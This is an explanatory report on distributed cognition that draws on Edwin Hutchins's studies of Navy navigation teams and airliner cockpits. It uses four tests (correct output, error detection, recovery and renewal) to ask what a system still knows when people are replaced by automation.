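# Distributed cognition and whether a system still knows when people drop out

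## What distributed cognition claims and what it means for a system to know

Distributed cognition is the theory that a group of people and their tools can remember, calculate and solve problems as one system, and that scientists should study thinking at that level as well as in individuals. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed it from fieldwork on United States Navy ships in the 1980s, and then in airliner cockpits. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) recalls that he went to sea to study how individuals think at work, and realised only after his first period aboard how much it mattered that the thinking was spread over a team. Other researchers have since applied the theory to telephone hotlines, programming teams and trauma wards, and it is popular among people who design computer systems.

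Near land, the officer directing a large ship needs its position every few minutes. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe a team of up to ten people who supply it, usually in a three-minute cycle. Some sight landmarks, while others record the bearings and draw them on a chart. No one on the team is aware of everything happening at any given moment, yet the team finds the position. Where, then, is the knowledge of how to find it, and is it still there if machines replace most of the team?

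Whether a system still knows after people drop out depends on how the work is done, not just on how many people remain. Seifert and Hutchins point out in *Learning from Error* that one person navigates alone for most of a voyage. The team assembles when the ship enters or leaves port, because the calculations may then come too fast for one person. A smaller crew therefore does not necessarily know less, and the same is true of workplaces where AI programs now do much of the work.

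### Thinking as information on the move

Hutchins kept one idea from older cognitive science, that thinking is a kind of computation, and applied it to the whole team. *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, by Blomberg, quotes Hutchins's definition of computation as the "creation, transformation, and propagation of representational states". A representational state is information in a particular physical form at a particular moment. For example, the direction of a lighthouse is first a reading in a telescopic sight, then a number spoken over a telephone line, then a log entry, then a pencil line on a chart. Each person or instrument that takes in such a state, changes it and passes it on is a node. Each step is trivial for whoever performs it, and the steps produce the ship's position when done in the right order.

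This vocabulary applies equally well to what happens inside a head and what happens on a chart table. Hutchins makes no special commitment about the computations inside individuals, except that they are part of a larger one. A description in terms of states and nodes therefore barely changes when a program replaces the sailor who kept the log. This is convenient for anyone studying automation, but the description might leave out something that only the sailor contributed. Hutchins himself calls the people in the system elements "who cannot be described entirely in computational terms", since rank and social ties affect who talks to whom, and how.

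*Distributed Cognition* (Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh, 2000) gives two principles that separate the approach from ordinary psychology. The first concerns the unit of analysis, meaning the thing whose cognition the researcher describes. Psychologists usually study one person, but Hollan and colleagues study whatever elements work together in the process, such as a bridge crew with its charts or a cockpit with its dials. The second widens the range of mechanisms that count as cognitive, so that handling an object or reading a number aloud can be a step in remembering, just as recalling it can. Hutchins argues that studying the larger unit reveals cognitive properties of groups that nobody could predict from the members alone. In his computer simulations of communities of simple neural networks, for instance, more communication between the members was not always better.

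Hollan and colleagues describe three ways a cognitive process can be distributed. It can be spread across the members of a group, as when one sailor takes a sighting and another plots it. It can involve both people and things, as when a navigator thinks with a chart. It can also be spread over time, so that the products of earlier work change what later work involves.

The last of these is the least obvious, but a rule for finding a ship's speed illustrates it. The navigator sets a pair of dividers to the distance on the chart that the ship covered in three minutes, moves the dividers to a scale marked in yards, and drops two zeros from the reading. In Hutchins's (2007) example, 1,500 yards means 15 knots. Three minutes is a twentieth of an hour and a nautical mile is roughly 2,000 yards, so converting to knots means multiplying by 20 and dividing by 2,000, which is the same as dividing by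 100. Because somebody worked this out once, navigators since then have been able to find the speed by measuring instead of calculating.

Writers often use "distributed cognition" interchangeably with "the extended mind", a related idea from philosophy. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that if something outside the head does a job that we would call cognitive inside the head, it is part of the cognitive process. On this view a notebook might be part of its owner's memory. Hutchins (2013), in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, sees two differences from his own approach. Extended-mind theorists pick out certain cases in which thinking extends beyond the body, while he treats all cognition, even within one brain, as the product of interacting parts. They also assume that the mind extends from a centre, the organism, while he looks for the centre by tracing where information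 flows most densely, and allows that some systems have several centres or none. A notebook therefore has no mind to extend once its owner is gone, but it is an open question what remains of the system on a ship's bridge when one navigator leaves.

Hutchins also concedes that no set of experiments could prove or disprove the distributed perspective, because it is a way of looking and makes no empirical claims of its own. It can therefore be applied to a system however few people are left. Experiments and accident reports can provide evidence about what a given system is able to do with its people and without them, but even that question assumes the system has an agreed purpose. Blomberg cites two researchers on human-computer interaction, Victor Kaptelinin and Bonnie Nardi, who think the approach suits highly structured systems with an overall goal, since without a goal it is hard to treat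 the activity as problem solving. Navigation easily meets that condition, but a loosely run office may not.

### Three senses of "the system knows"

Saying that a system knows something can mean that it holds correct information, such as a ship's position marked on a chart. It can mean that the system reliably does its task. Or, in the strong sense, it can mean that somebody in the system has endorsed knowledge, meaning that the person grasps the claim and can vouch for it. According to Blomberg, the philosopher Ronald Giere holds that only the plotter and perhaps one or two others know where the ship is, and that the chart does not. Philosophers dispute whether a team can literally know anything, but the three senses are distinct whoever is right.

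A post office queue shows how a system can have information that no one in it has in full. Hutchins describes queuing as a public way to record and remember the order in which people arrived. People's positions in the line are the record, which changes when someone is served and leaves. Suppose twelve people are waiting. The line holds the correct order and the clerk serves people in that order, so the post office has the information and performs the task. Yet probably nobody in the room could recite the order of arrival. Each person knows only part of it, such as having come in after the man with the parcel.

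If the clerk serves whoever catches her eye, the line is still as accurate a record of who came first, but the office no longer serves people in that order. If a fire alarm empties the building, the record is gone and the office can't serve people in order of arrival for the moment, but the man with the parcel still remembers that he was ahead of the woman in the green coat. If enough people on the pavement remember who was ahead of whom, they can form the queue again.

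Hutchins adds that the sequence appears only when someone sees the row of bodies as a queue, which takes a practice that the people present have learned. If nobody knew the practice, twelve people would be standing in a line with no order of service. This complicates the idea of merely holding information, because the row alone does not contain the sequence.

Real navigators can similarly perform reliably without understanding their methods. Hutchins remarks that virtually all of them know the speed rule and can use it, but few know why it works. This causes no problems as long as the plotting interval stays at three minutes. If it changed, those who could derive the rule could also adjust it, and the others would have to ask how.

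### Four tests

A post office could replace its line with a machine that hands out numbered tickets. On an ordinary day, customers would get the same service in the same order. But someone who cuts into a line does so in front of the person he displaces, who will usually object. If the machine's roll restarts and it issues a second number 40, nobody may notice until two people walk up to the counter.

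Seifert and Hutchins found a similar gap between output and inner workings in navigation teams at sea. All the teams they observed did their job satisfactorily, but close study of the recordings showed surprisingly high rates of error. The teams themselves corrected virtually all of these errors before the final product. Seifert and Hutchins give no figures, so this is a qualitative finding from several ships, but it is enough to show that we can infer little from a good product about how the system produced it.

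This report therefore uses four tests to judge what a system still knows: correct output, error detection, recovery and renewal. The grouping is the report's own and not part of Hutchins's theory, though each test comes from something he observed.

Correct output is the simplest of them. It means that the position is right, the aircraft arrives, or the answer is true. It is also the easiest to measure, so people report it most often.

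Error detection is the system's ability to notice that its own output is wrong. According to Seifert and Hutchins, the detector needs access to the faulty behaviour or some sign of it, and enough knowledge of the process, or expectation about the result, to see that something is wrong. The detector must also be paying attention, which is harder under a heavy workload. Perspective also matters, because people who use a number differently notice different faults in it. A sailor reading a bearing off a scale may treat it as three digits, whereas the plotter has to turn it into a direction on the chart and will notice if it points somewhere absurd. Removing a person can take away any of these conditions without making the output worse until the next error occurs.

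Recovery is the ability to keep doing the task after a part fails. The model case, analysed in Hutchins's *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (1991), is a ship that lost an important piece of navigational equipment while entering harbour. After a rather chaotic search, the team settled into a new, stable way of working, and Hutchins argues that the organisation found this solution before any of its members could have described it. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation* summarises an earlier chapter in which he attributed such robustness to overlapping knowledge: people had worked in one another's positions, could see one another's work and could step in. His project page, *Embodied Practices of Ship Navigation*, describes his later hypothesis that the way navigators use their bodies also contributes. If so, a replacement that handles the same information might still recover less well.

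Renewal is the ability to produce the competent people or parts that will run the system next. Seifert and Hutchins argue that a working team has to deliver its result and reproduce itself at the same time, because experts leave, novices arrive, and much of what cooperation requires can be learned only on the job. On Navy ships, novices start with the simplest tasks and move up, so senior staff can supervise and demonstrate the work of those below them. The University of St Andrews' *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles* also describes this career path. Problems with renewal can take years to show, because a system can keep passing the other three tests with people it can no longer replace.

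None of the four measures assessed knowledge directly. Someone who understands the work can obviously help detect errors and recover from them, but a well-built system could conceivably do both even if nobody in it understands the work.

### The monitoring role

People often drop out of a system gradually. A machine takes over a task, and a person stays on to monitor it and steps in only when something looks wrong. Seifert and Hutchins described a similar job in which a person monitored other people. Some ships had an evaluator, a qualified navigator who did none of the calculations but watched how the others did them and whether the result matched the world outside. Ship captains and senior airline captains have a comparable duty. Seifert and Hutchins call people in these roles task monitors, as opposed to task doers.

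Seifert and Hutchins treat keeping the evaluator out of the calculating as a trade-off. An evaluator who joined in might lower the rate of error, but fewer of the remaining errors might be noticed. One who stands back will probably catch more, though often later than someone checking the figures as they were produced, and the team has one fewer person calculating. Seifert and Hutchins knew of no way to quantify this trade-off.

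The evaluator had advantages that a person watching a machine may lack. The work was done in the open by people who spoke their numbers aloud, and the evaluator already knew how to do it. A person watching an automatic system sees what its designers chose to display, and may not have performed the task for years, or ever.

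## Field study of a Navy navigation team

Edwin Hutchins studied navigation on Navy ships in the 1980s. Near land, sailors still worked out the ship's position by hand and spoke most of the numbers aloud, so an observer could follow the work from one person to the next.

Hutchins came to study navigation more or less by accident. In November 1980, he recalls in the introduction to *Cognition in the Wild*, he was aboard a Navy ship to study the crew who ran its steam plant. After most of a week below the waterline he felt a little claustrophobic, so he spent his last few hours on the navigation bridge as the ship sailed down Puget Sound to Seattle. He recorded 61 engine and helm commands in the final 75 minutes, but became more interested in the navigation team.

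The project began in the summer of 1984. Hutchins was then a civilian psychologist at a Navy research laboratory in San Diego, which let him choose his topic freely and made it easier to get aboard ships. He was also an experienced navigator of racing yachts. Seifert and Hutchins took notes on every ship they observed, made long audio recordings on two, and recorded sound and video on another. Hutchins later named this method cognitive ethnography, which means closely observing and recording real work to trace how information moves and changes in it. The book centres on a helicopter transport, which Hutchins calls by the pseudonym *Palau*, as it enters and leaves San Diego harbour. He also changed the sailors' names, but he transcribed their conversations directly from the recordings.

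The sociologist of science Bruno Latour, who reviewed the book alongside Keller and Bazerman, thought navigation was an unusually good subject because the team can't give up. Shoppers in an earlier study of everyday arithmetic abandoned sums they could not do, but a team navigating a channel has to find the ship's position whatever happens.

### The fix cycle

Navigators call a position found from landmarks a fix, and Hutchins calls the repeated routine that produces it the fix cycle.

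The cycle starts on the chart, where a navigator estimates the ship's position at the next fix and picks three landmarks to sight from there. Hutchins explains in *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things* that the lines drawn from these landmarks should cross at steep angles. If two lines cross at a shallow angle, a small error in either one moves the crossing point a long way.

Suppose one landmark is a lighthouse in the direction 075, or 75 degrees clockwise from north (the number is invented). Two sailors, the pelorus operators, stand on opposite sides of the ship, each with an alidade, a telescopic sight that also shows a compass scale. The scale gets its readings from the ship's gyrocompass, which finds true north from the earth's rotation, not magnetism. At the signal, the operator on the lighthouse side lines up the sight and reads the scale, turning the lighthouse's direction into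 a three-digit number.

The operator speaks the digits into a telephone circuit. On the bridge a recorder writes them in the bearing log, where they remain for anyone to check, and repeats them aloud for the plotter.

The plotter turns the digits back into a direction. He sets the movable arm of a protractor, called a hoey, to 75 degrees. He then lays the hoey on the chart so that its base lines up with the chart's north and the arm runs through the printed lighthouse, and draws a short pencil line along the arm, near where he expects the ship to be. If the bearing was right, the ship is somewhere on this line, which is called a line of position. Hutchins calls measuring the bearing an analogue-to-digital conversion and plotting it a digital-to-analogue one, as noted in a discussion among mariners, *One Knot (could have been) Equal about 1.5 Degrees*.

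The other two bearings take the same route, and the three lines enclose a small triangle, which is the fix. Meanwhile another sailor measures the water's depth. According to Keller and Bazerman, the team also periodically compares its visual fixes with readings from radar, satellite and other devices.

Hutchins insists that each of these tools gives its user "a different sort of cognitive problem" (quoted in Latour) rather than strengthening anyone's mental abilities. A sailor with an alidade finds a direction by lining up a sight and reading a number, and a sailor with a hoey combines directions by lining up a straight edge. Each sailor therefore needs fewer abilities than the team's accomplishments would suggest, and changing an instrument changes which abilities its user needs.

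### The fix triangle

Two bearing lines are enough to give a position, since any two lines that are not parallel cross somewhere. But if the operator reads 085 instead of 075, the two lines still cross, and nothing on the chart looks wrong. A third line will pass close to the crossing point only if all three bearings are about right.

The lines almost never meet at a single point, and navigators accept a small triangle. The plotter can infer from a large triangle that something went wrong, but not at which step. Someone may have misread the scale, misheard the number, sighted the wrong landmark or set the hoey badly. Hutchins (2010) writes in *Enaction, Imagination, and Insight* that a navigator's confidence in a fix is inversely proportional to the size of the triangle.

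Some faults don't show up in the triangle. If a compass error shifts all three bearings by the same amount, and the ship happens to lie on the circle through the three landmarks, the lines still meet at one point, but it's the wrong point. This happens because a shared error leaves the angles between the bearings unchanged, and those angles are the same all along that stretch of the circle. If the ship is off the circle, a shared error does open up the triangle.

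The operators could catch some errors before they reach the chart if they thought of a bearing as a direction as well as three digits. The gyrocompass display showed only part of the compass circle, and Seifert and Hutchins suggested adding an indication of all 360 degrees. An operator who can see that the lighthouse lies to the east would then probably hesitate before reporting 210. The change needs no extra people, but its drawback is that an operator who expects a certain reading may misread the scale to match it.

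### Promotion through the jobs

Sailors on the navigation teams start with the simplest jobs, which gather data, and move up to jobs that process it. Whoever receives a bad number has therefore usually done the job that produced it, which helps them understand how the error arose. Seifert and Hutchins say that this overlap is not a necessary feature of such systems, nor apparently an intentional one.

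In one example, a novice had to work out how far west a ship could go and still be back in harbour at 1600. It was noon, and the ship was already directly west of the harbour entrance. The novice measured how far the ship sailed in an hour and marked a point four times that distance from the entrance, far out to sea. A more experienced quartermaster (a sailor who specialises in navigation) saw the mark and objected that the ship could not sail that far west and still be back in time.

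The novice had calculated how far the ship could be from harbour if it spent all four hours coming home. The correct method is to take the four hours, subtract the time the ship needs to get home from its present position, and sail west for half of what remains. If the harbour were an hour away, for instance, the ship would have three hours to spare, so it could sail west for an hour and a half and take two and a half hours to return. The quartermaster objected to the faulty step itself, and Seifert and Hutchins take this as a sign that he had reconstructed the novice's reasoning. Someone who had never worked with a chart would have found it much harder to do so.

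Experienced navigators teach partly by arranging tasks so that novices can start doing useful work, according to *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 6*, a UCSD guide to the book. But explanation takes time, and the person who notices an error usually has his own job to finish. Seifert and Hutchins report that feedback was sometimes only a complaint or a call to do better. An apprentice system, in which two people do the work of one, would leave more time to explain but would need more people.

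The simplest job under this arrangement is also training for the harder ones. If a ship replaced its pelorus operators with a sensor, the current plotter would lose little, because he has taken bearings himself and knows how they go wrong. His successor, however, would receive bearings without ever having taken one. Seifert and Hutchins did not study such a ship, and this is an inference from their account of how sailors acquired the skill.

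### The gyrocompass failure

Hutchins was filming on the bridge of a large ship when its main gyrocompass failed, just as the ship was entering a narrow channel. The failure affected an early step in the fix cycle. The pelorus operators could still sight landmarks, but they could no longer read true bearings, only relative bearings, which are the angles between the ship's bow and the landmarks. To convert these to true bearings, the team used the magnetic compass to find which way the bow was pointing.

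A magnetic compass needs two corrections. Variation is the angle between magnetic north and true north in the local area. Deviation is a smaller error that comes from the magnetic surroundings of the compass on that particular ship, and it changes with the ship's heading. Navigators measure it in advance and post the values on a card near the compass. The full calculation is:

true bearing = relative bearing + compass heading + deviation + variation (modulo 360)

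"Modulo 360" means that if the total is 360 or more, the navigator subtracts 360, because the compass starts again at north. For example, if the compass heading is 208, the deviation is 3 and the variation is 14, the ship's true heading is 208 + 3 + 14 = 225, which is southwest. The real team found the deviation of 3 degrees, and the other numbers are invented.

| Landmark | Relative bearing | Relative bearing + 225 | True bearing | Result if the navigator forgets deviation |
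|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | 015 | 240 | 240 | 237 |
| Water tower | 130 | 355 | 355 | 352 |
| Chimney | 250 | 475 | 115 | 112 |

If each landmark is 2,000 yards away, a 3-degree error makes every line in the last column miss the ship's real position by about 105 yards. The three lines then enclose a triangle with sides of roughly 350 to 380 yards.

The real team also left out deviation. Hutchins reports that they tried various ways of adding compass heading, variation and relative bearing, and plotted 38 lines of position, enough for more than twelve fixes, before anyone realised that deviation was missing.

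The plotter found the error after the triangles had become so large that he swore about them. He and his teammates had rechecked all three lines of one especially bad fix, testing at least one possible source of error in each, without finding the fault. He then laid the hoey along the first line and turned it slightly clockwise, which would make the triangle smaller, and did the same with the second. He said the bearing of the third landmark to himself, "one two zero", and began to move the hoey's arm towards 120. Then he drew a sharp breath, stopped, and put the tool down. He checked the deviation card by the magnetic compass, came back to the chart table and told the others to "add three to everything". The new lines made a small triangle.

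Turning a line clockwise on the chart increases its bearing. All three bearings were therefore slightly too low, as they would be if a compass correction had been forgotten. Hutchins thinks the plotter did part of this reasoning with his hands, because he was still anticipating the clockwise turn when he looked at the scale, and together these gave him the idea of a slightly larger number. Hutchins calls the central steps speculative and says the final step, in which the plotter recognised the small number as deviation, cannot be observed.

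### From nine additions to five

The team now had the right formula but still had to compute it quickly enough for a moving ship. Each true bearing is the sum of four numbers, which takes three additions, so three bearings take nine. But three of the four numbers describe the ship rather than the landmark and are the same for all sightings at a given moment. Adding those three once to get the true heading takes two additions. Each landmark's relative bearing then takes one more, so three bearings take five additions in total. Six bearings would take eight instead of eighteen.

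This saving depends on adding the numbers in a suitable order. The team tried 13 different orderings, according to *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 8*, UCSD's guide to the chapter on this episode. The order changes the subtotals but not the total. Someone who starts with the water tower's relative bearing and adds the compass heading gets 130 + 208 = 338, which is useless for the next landmark and doesn't correspond to any direction a navigator cares about. Someone who starts with the compass heading and adds deviation gets 211, the ship's magnetic heading. Adding variation then gives 225, the true heading. The Nautical Almanac's *Compass Conversions* calls these steps, from compass to magnetic to true, "correcting".

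The true heading is also a convenient place to divide the work, because one person can calculate it while another adds the relative bearings, and they only need to pass one number between them. This probably helps explain why the team's final arrangement was stable, since any other order would have required more arithmetic or more talking.

In his 1991 paper, Hutchins attributes the new division of labour to many small adjustments by individuals, each adapting to what their own part of the task seemed to demand, rather than to somebody seeing these advantages and reorganising the team. Some parts of the response do look like the result of conscious reflection. According to UCSD's guide, the organisation of the calculation depended on which numbers were available at each moment. For example, if a relative bearing comes over the telephone before anyone has read the compass, it is natural to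 start with the relative bearing. The next person then has to work with the resulting subtotal, and may change what he asks for next time.

The recordings are good evidence that nobody announced a plan and that the order kept changing, but weaker evidence of what each man privately understood. Finding deviation was also very different from dividing the labour. One man found it, because he already knew that magnetic compasses have deviation. If everyone had only known how to add the numbers they received, the team might have settled into an efficient routine that produced wrong bearings.

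### What depended on people

The deviation card stayed beside the compass while the team plotted 38 bad lines, so the correct information was aboard the ship the whole time. But nobody used the card until the plotter worked out what was missing.

Before the failure, correct output depended heavily on the gyrocompass, so sailors who treated a bearing as just three digits could produce good fixes. When the gyrocompass failed, a full team that included experienced navigators did badly for quite a long time. Having plenty of people did not prevent this, although it may have helped the team recover.

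Error detection needed both the people and the method. Taking three bearings makes a fault visible on paper for any crew that follows the rule. Someone then has to look at the triangle and decide that it is too large. A simple program could make that judgement faster, but it might not have found the cause, because the individual lines had passed their checks and the mistake was in a procedure that everyone was following.

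The team also could not have recovered without the magnetic compass and its card. A second team may have helped too. A contributor to the gCaptain forum, who saw navigation teams at work on US Navy bridges from 1972 to 1987, praises Hutchins's 1990 chapter for its accuracy but says that it leaves out the people in a separate compartment who plotted the ship's position by radar while the bridge team took visual bearings. Their plot was used for comparison and as an immediate backup. If a team like that was working during the gyrocompass failure, the ship had more ways of finding its position than the people on the bridge did. So whether "the system" could cope depends partly on whether that means the bridge or the whole ship.

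Renewal depended most on people, and it continued even during the emergency. When the plotter called for three degrees, a teammate connected the correction with the use of relative bearings and asked, "Add three? Because we're shooting relative?" The plotter replied that it was because of the southwest heading, and so briefly explained that deviation depends on the ship's direction. If a computer had applied the correction automatically, the teammate would have had no reason to ask.

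Hutchins compares the Navy's methods with those of Micronesian navigators, who divide the work between people and instruments differently and cross the open ocean without charts. They judge their progress by how islands beside their route, some of them imaginary, shift against the background of the stars. He argues that the same abstract description of the problem fits both traditions. Both crews know how to find their position, but a Micronesian crew that lost its navigator would lose far more of that knowledge than a Navy team that lost its plotter.

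### Limits of the ship study

The gyrocompass failure is a single case, and nobody has a recording of a smaller or less experienced team on the same ship in the same channel to compare it with. We therefore know that this team recovered from the failure, but not how many people the recovery required.

A warship is also not a typical workplace. Keller and Bazerman note that manuals, training and military discipline closely regulate the work, whereas researchers of collaboration more often study people who improvise. They think the findings also apply to commercial ships and yachts, which similar teams navigate. In the same symposium, Latour objected that Hutchins's analysis stops at the edge of the ship and treats the landmarks as just part of the world. A landmark is useful to a navigator partly because engineers and mapmakers ashore have put it on the chart. By the same reasoning, a ship's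 bridge with no one on it would still depend on people elsewhere.

Ships have also changed since then, and in 2010 Hutchins already described paper charts and manual plotting as past practice. According to The Nautical Almanac's *Compasses*, some newer compasses adjust for both deviation and variation automatically and give the true heading. A crew with one of these could not forget to add deviation, but would have less reason to learn what it is. Satellite receivers can now supply the ship's position, which removes most of the fix cycle but allows new kinds of failure, such as the one that grounded the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* in 1995.

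Hutchins later wrote that the book contains "almost nothing" about how the navigators used their bodies, and that its account of the gyrocompass episode did not explain how the plotter discovered the missing term. When he returned to the videos, he found five ways navigators represented a line of position. They might look at the chart and imagine the line, sweep a finger through the air about half a metre above the chart, trace the line on or near the paper, lay the hoey roughly in place, or draw the line in pencil. Only the pencil line is officially part of the task. An engineer who automated position plotting from its official description would leave out the other four, including the rough movements of the hoey that the plotter was making just before he found the error.

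## Field studies of airliner cockpits

In the late 1980s Hutchins moved his fieldwork from ships to airliners, where two people work with far more automatic equipment than a ship's bridge had. Over six years he observed more than 100 flights from the cockpit. He also held a commercial pilot's licence and took the full training course for the Boeing 747-400, which helped him understand what he was watching.

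In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), the best-known paper from this work, Hutchins examines how airline crews work out a handful of speeds before every landing and act on each at the right moment. He thought the technical detail of a real flight would overwhelm readers who aren't pilots, so he describes a typical approach in a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet, based on an airline's manual and his own observations.

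### Why the speeds change

Engineers shape an airliner's wings for fast flight. If the aircraft flies too slowly, the wings stall, which means that they abruptly stop producing enough lift and the aircraft loses height. To fly slowly enough to land, the crew extends slats from the front edge of the wing and flaps from the back edge. The standard formula for the speed at which a wing stalls shows why this helps:

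stall speed = √(2 × weight ÷ (air density × wing area × maximum lift coefficient))

The lift coefficient measures how much lift a wing of a given shape gets from the air moving past it. Slats and flaps increase both the wing's area and its maximum lift coefficient, which lowers the stall speed. A heavier aircraft stalls at a higher speed, so the crew needs a different set of speeds depending on the aircraft's load and remaining fuel.

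Each wing setting has a minimum manoeuvring speed, which leaves a safe margin above the stall. Crews can't extend everything early as a precaution, because fast air puts a heavy load on the flaps. They have to change the wing setting close to particular speeds. The landing speed, called Vref, is a compromise. A faster aircraft is easier to control and can climb away if the landing goes wrong, but it needs more runway and hits harder in a crash.

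### One approach in an MD-80

While the aircraft is in the air, one pilot controls it and is called the pilot flying. The other handles the radio, the checklists and the aircraft's systems. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when there is not much else to do, this second pilot reads the aircraft's weight from a display. In Hutchins's illustration it is 121,600 pounds. The pilot then opens a booklet of cards, usually printed for every 2,000 pounds, at the card for 122,000:

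| Wing setting | Minimum manoeuvring speed (knots) | Landing speed, Vref (knots) |
|---|---|---|
| Slats in, flaps in | 227 | |
| Slats out, flaps in | 177 | |
| Slats out, flaps 11° | 155 | |
| Slats out, flaps 15° | 152 | |
| Slats out, flaps 28° | 142 | 132 |
| Slats out, flaps 40° | 137 | 128 |

The second pilot puts the card where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud. Each pilot has a round airspeed dial with four black markers, called speed bugs, that slide by hand around its rim. Both pilots set their bugs to 227, 177, 152 and 128, and the pilot flying repeats the numbers so that the other can check them. A fifth marker inside the dial, called the salmon bug after its orange colour, shows the target speed given to the automatic flight systems.

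Below 10,000 feet the aircraft may not exceed 250 knots, and at about 7,000 feet above the airport the crew begins to slow it further. As the airspeed nears 227 knots, the pilot flying calls "Flaps 0", which means slats out and flaps still in. The other pilot should check that the speed suits that setting before moving the flap handle to the matching label. Some airlines require both pilots to confirm that the slats have come out before the aircraft slows below 227 knots. The pilot flying calls for 11 or 15 degrees of flap near 177 knots, and for 28 degrees near 152. At about 1,000 feet the crew selects the final setting, here 40 degrees.

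During the final approach each pilot compares the markers on his own dial with those on the other pilot's dial and with the card, and says aloud that they agree. At 500 feet above the airport the second pilot might call "Five hundred feet, plus four, seven down", meaning that the aircraft is 4 knots above its target speed and descending at 700 feet a minute. From then on he calls out the speed whenever it is more than 5 knots off target.

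### Where the speeds are

| Information | What holds it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds for every weight | The booklet | The life of the aircraft |
| The weight the crew chose | The page left open | The rest of the flight |
| Speeds for this approach | The markers on both dials | This approach |
| Which wing setting goes with which marker | The pilots | As long as they remember their training |
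| How far the speed is off target | A spoken call | A moment, unless the listener remembers it |
| When to change the wing | No single person or object | The crew works it out at each change |

Only the item in the last row exists purely through coordination. The needle shows the speed, the markers divide the dial into regions, one pilot names the next region, and the other moves a handle to the setting with that name. If one of these steps fails, the wing may not change shape at the right time, even though every number is still on display.

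Hutchins writes, "Speed bugs do not help pilots remember speeds", although crews and designers often call these markers memory aids. Once a pilot has set a marker at 177, he can forget the number and watch for the needle to get near the marker. Without it, he would have to recall the speed, read the dial and compare the two. He still has to know which wing setting each marker stands for, because the four black markers on the dial are unlabelled. Pilots probably also remember some of the numbers, but Hutchins concedes that he can't tell how well or for how long.

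The pilots also used the salmon bug in a way nobody had designed it for. Its base is about 10 knots wide at approach speeds, so if the needle points to any part of it, the aircraft is within 5 knots of its target. An engineer who wrote the specifications for a similar Boeing instrument told Hutchins that they don't give the width of the base. In the drawings, the base just fits between two large tick marks, so it never hides more than one of them.

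The same speeds appear on a card, in speech and on two dials, so a copying error shows up as a mismatch. The weight display is a few inches above the card's usual position, so either pilot can also check that the card is the right one. If the booklet goes missing, the operating manual has the same speeds. In principle, the cockpit is good at detecting errors and has at least one means of recovery. Hutchins never saw a crew fail to compute and set the speeds, so he could not observe what happens after such a failure.

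### Two pilots and one clearance

Hutchins and Tove Klausen also analysed a recording of an airline crew in a flight simulator to study how pilots come to expect the same things. In *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow*, Hutchins explains this with the example of clearances, the radio messages in which air traffic controllers tell a crew what it may do.

Suppose a controller clears the aircraft to descend. Both pilots normally listen to the frequency, but only one answers. Both know whose job it is to answer, and each knows that the other knows. So if no answer comes, the pilot flying can infer that his colleague may have missed the message, or may be busy or puzzled by it. Because he heard the message too, he can repeat it. If a pilot flying alone missed the message, nobody beside him would notice, although the controller might call again after getting no reply.

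In the late 1980s a major airline added a procedure for setting a new altitude. One pilot sets the altitude in a window on the control panel, says it aloud and keeps pointing at the window until the other has read the number back from it. Hutchins argues that noticing an error requires comparing at least two representations of the same thing. By his count, the new procedure gives the pilots eight opportunities to make such a comparison, while the standard one gave four. He does not say how many more errors the crews caught.

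Pilots also share information unintentionally. In the Boeing 727, a wheel that adjusted the aircraft's balance (its trim) made a noise as it spun, so each pilot could hear when the other was changing the trim. Later cockpits lost many useful sounds like this one, although they had many new alarms.

### The airspeed tape

When screens replaced mechanical instruments, most manufacturers switched from a round airspeed dial to a tape. The tape is a vertical strip of numbers that moves as the speed changes and shows only the part of the scale near the current speed. It is accurate and easy to read. A designer who thinks an airspeed indicator only has to show the airspeed would expect the tape to work as well as the dial.

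The dial always showed the whole range of speeds at which the aircraft could fly, and it looked different at high and low speeds, so pilots could tell out of the corner of their eye roughly where their speed fell in that range. The tape looks much the same at any speed. It shows whether the aircraft is faster or slower than its target, but usually not how close the aircraft is to the limits of safe flight. To judge that, the pilot has to look straight at the tape, read a number and think about it. Hollan and colleagues say that pilots only rarely think of their speed as a number, and that manufacturers had "inadvertently removed" the features pilots relied on.

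With the airspeed tapes, both pilots were still present and the correct speed was still displayed, but the cockpit had lost a quick way of relating that speed to the other speeds that matter. So a system can lose part of its memory without losing any of its people, and they may be unable to say what is missing. Many pilots told researchers they were uncomfortable with the tapes but had difficulty explaining why.

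The evidence that this made flying less safe is weaker. Hutchins mentions at least one fatal accident that others had linked to pilots losing track of their speed while using a tape, but he gives no details. He does not compare how well pilots perform with dials and with tapes. Hollan and colleagues proposed recording pilots' eye movements to find out whether they can use an airspeed display without looking directly at it.

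Boeing responded in the 737-700 by drawing the old dial on a screen and labeling the markers. Hutchins designed a different tape, which always shows the aircraft's full range of safe speeds and has a box that moves up and down within it. Once somebody had identified the lost feature, designers could recover it without bringing back an old instrument or adding a crew member.

New displays can also show both pilots something that one used to work out in his head. Suppose an older airliner such as the DC-10 has to lose 10,000 feet before a point 40 nautical miles ahead and is covering 8 miles a minute. The pilot divides 40 by 8 to get five minutes, then 10,000 by 5 to get a descent rate of 2,000 feet a minute. In some Boeing cockpits, the map shows a green arc where the aircraft will reach the chosen altitude if it continues as it is. The pilot adjusts the descent until the arc falls short of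 the point. Both pilots have the arc on their own maps, so the second can see at a glance whether the plan is working.

### Errors that pass every check

Hutchins calls the cockpit "a surprisingly redundant system". This redundancy may help the crew catch a wrong speed, but it helps little if every copy of the number comes from the same mistake.

If the crew opened the booklet at 112,000 pounds instead of 122,000, the speeds on that card would be roughly 4 percent too low, about 123 knots for landing instead of 128, because stall speed varies with the square root of weight. The pilots could then read the card correctly, set both dials correctly and confirm that everything agreed. The navigation team had a similar problem when the ship's compass failed, because rechecking each bearing could not reveal a correction that was missing from all of them. In the MD-80, only comparing the card's weight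 with the weight display would expose the mistake, and even that would fail if the displayed weight were wrong too.

*Analysis of joint cognitive systems* (2010), a doctoral thesis from Brazil, uses ethnographic fieldwork in commercial aviation to study this kind of failure in the calculation of take-off speeds. It sorts the ways the calculation can go wrong into 12 typical patterns and identifies four vulnerabilities in how crews work. First, any representation in the cockpit is partial, so a weight on a screen, for instance, does not show where it came from. Second, some steps need a pilot to interpret what he sees. Third, the pilots and the automation do not always coordinate in the standard order. Fourth, the controls against failure are accurate but inadequate, presumably because a check can correctly confirm that two numbers match when both are wrong.

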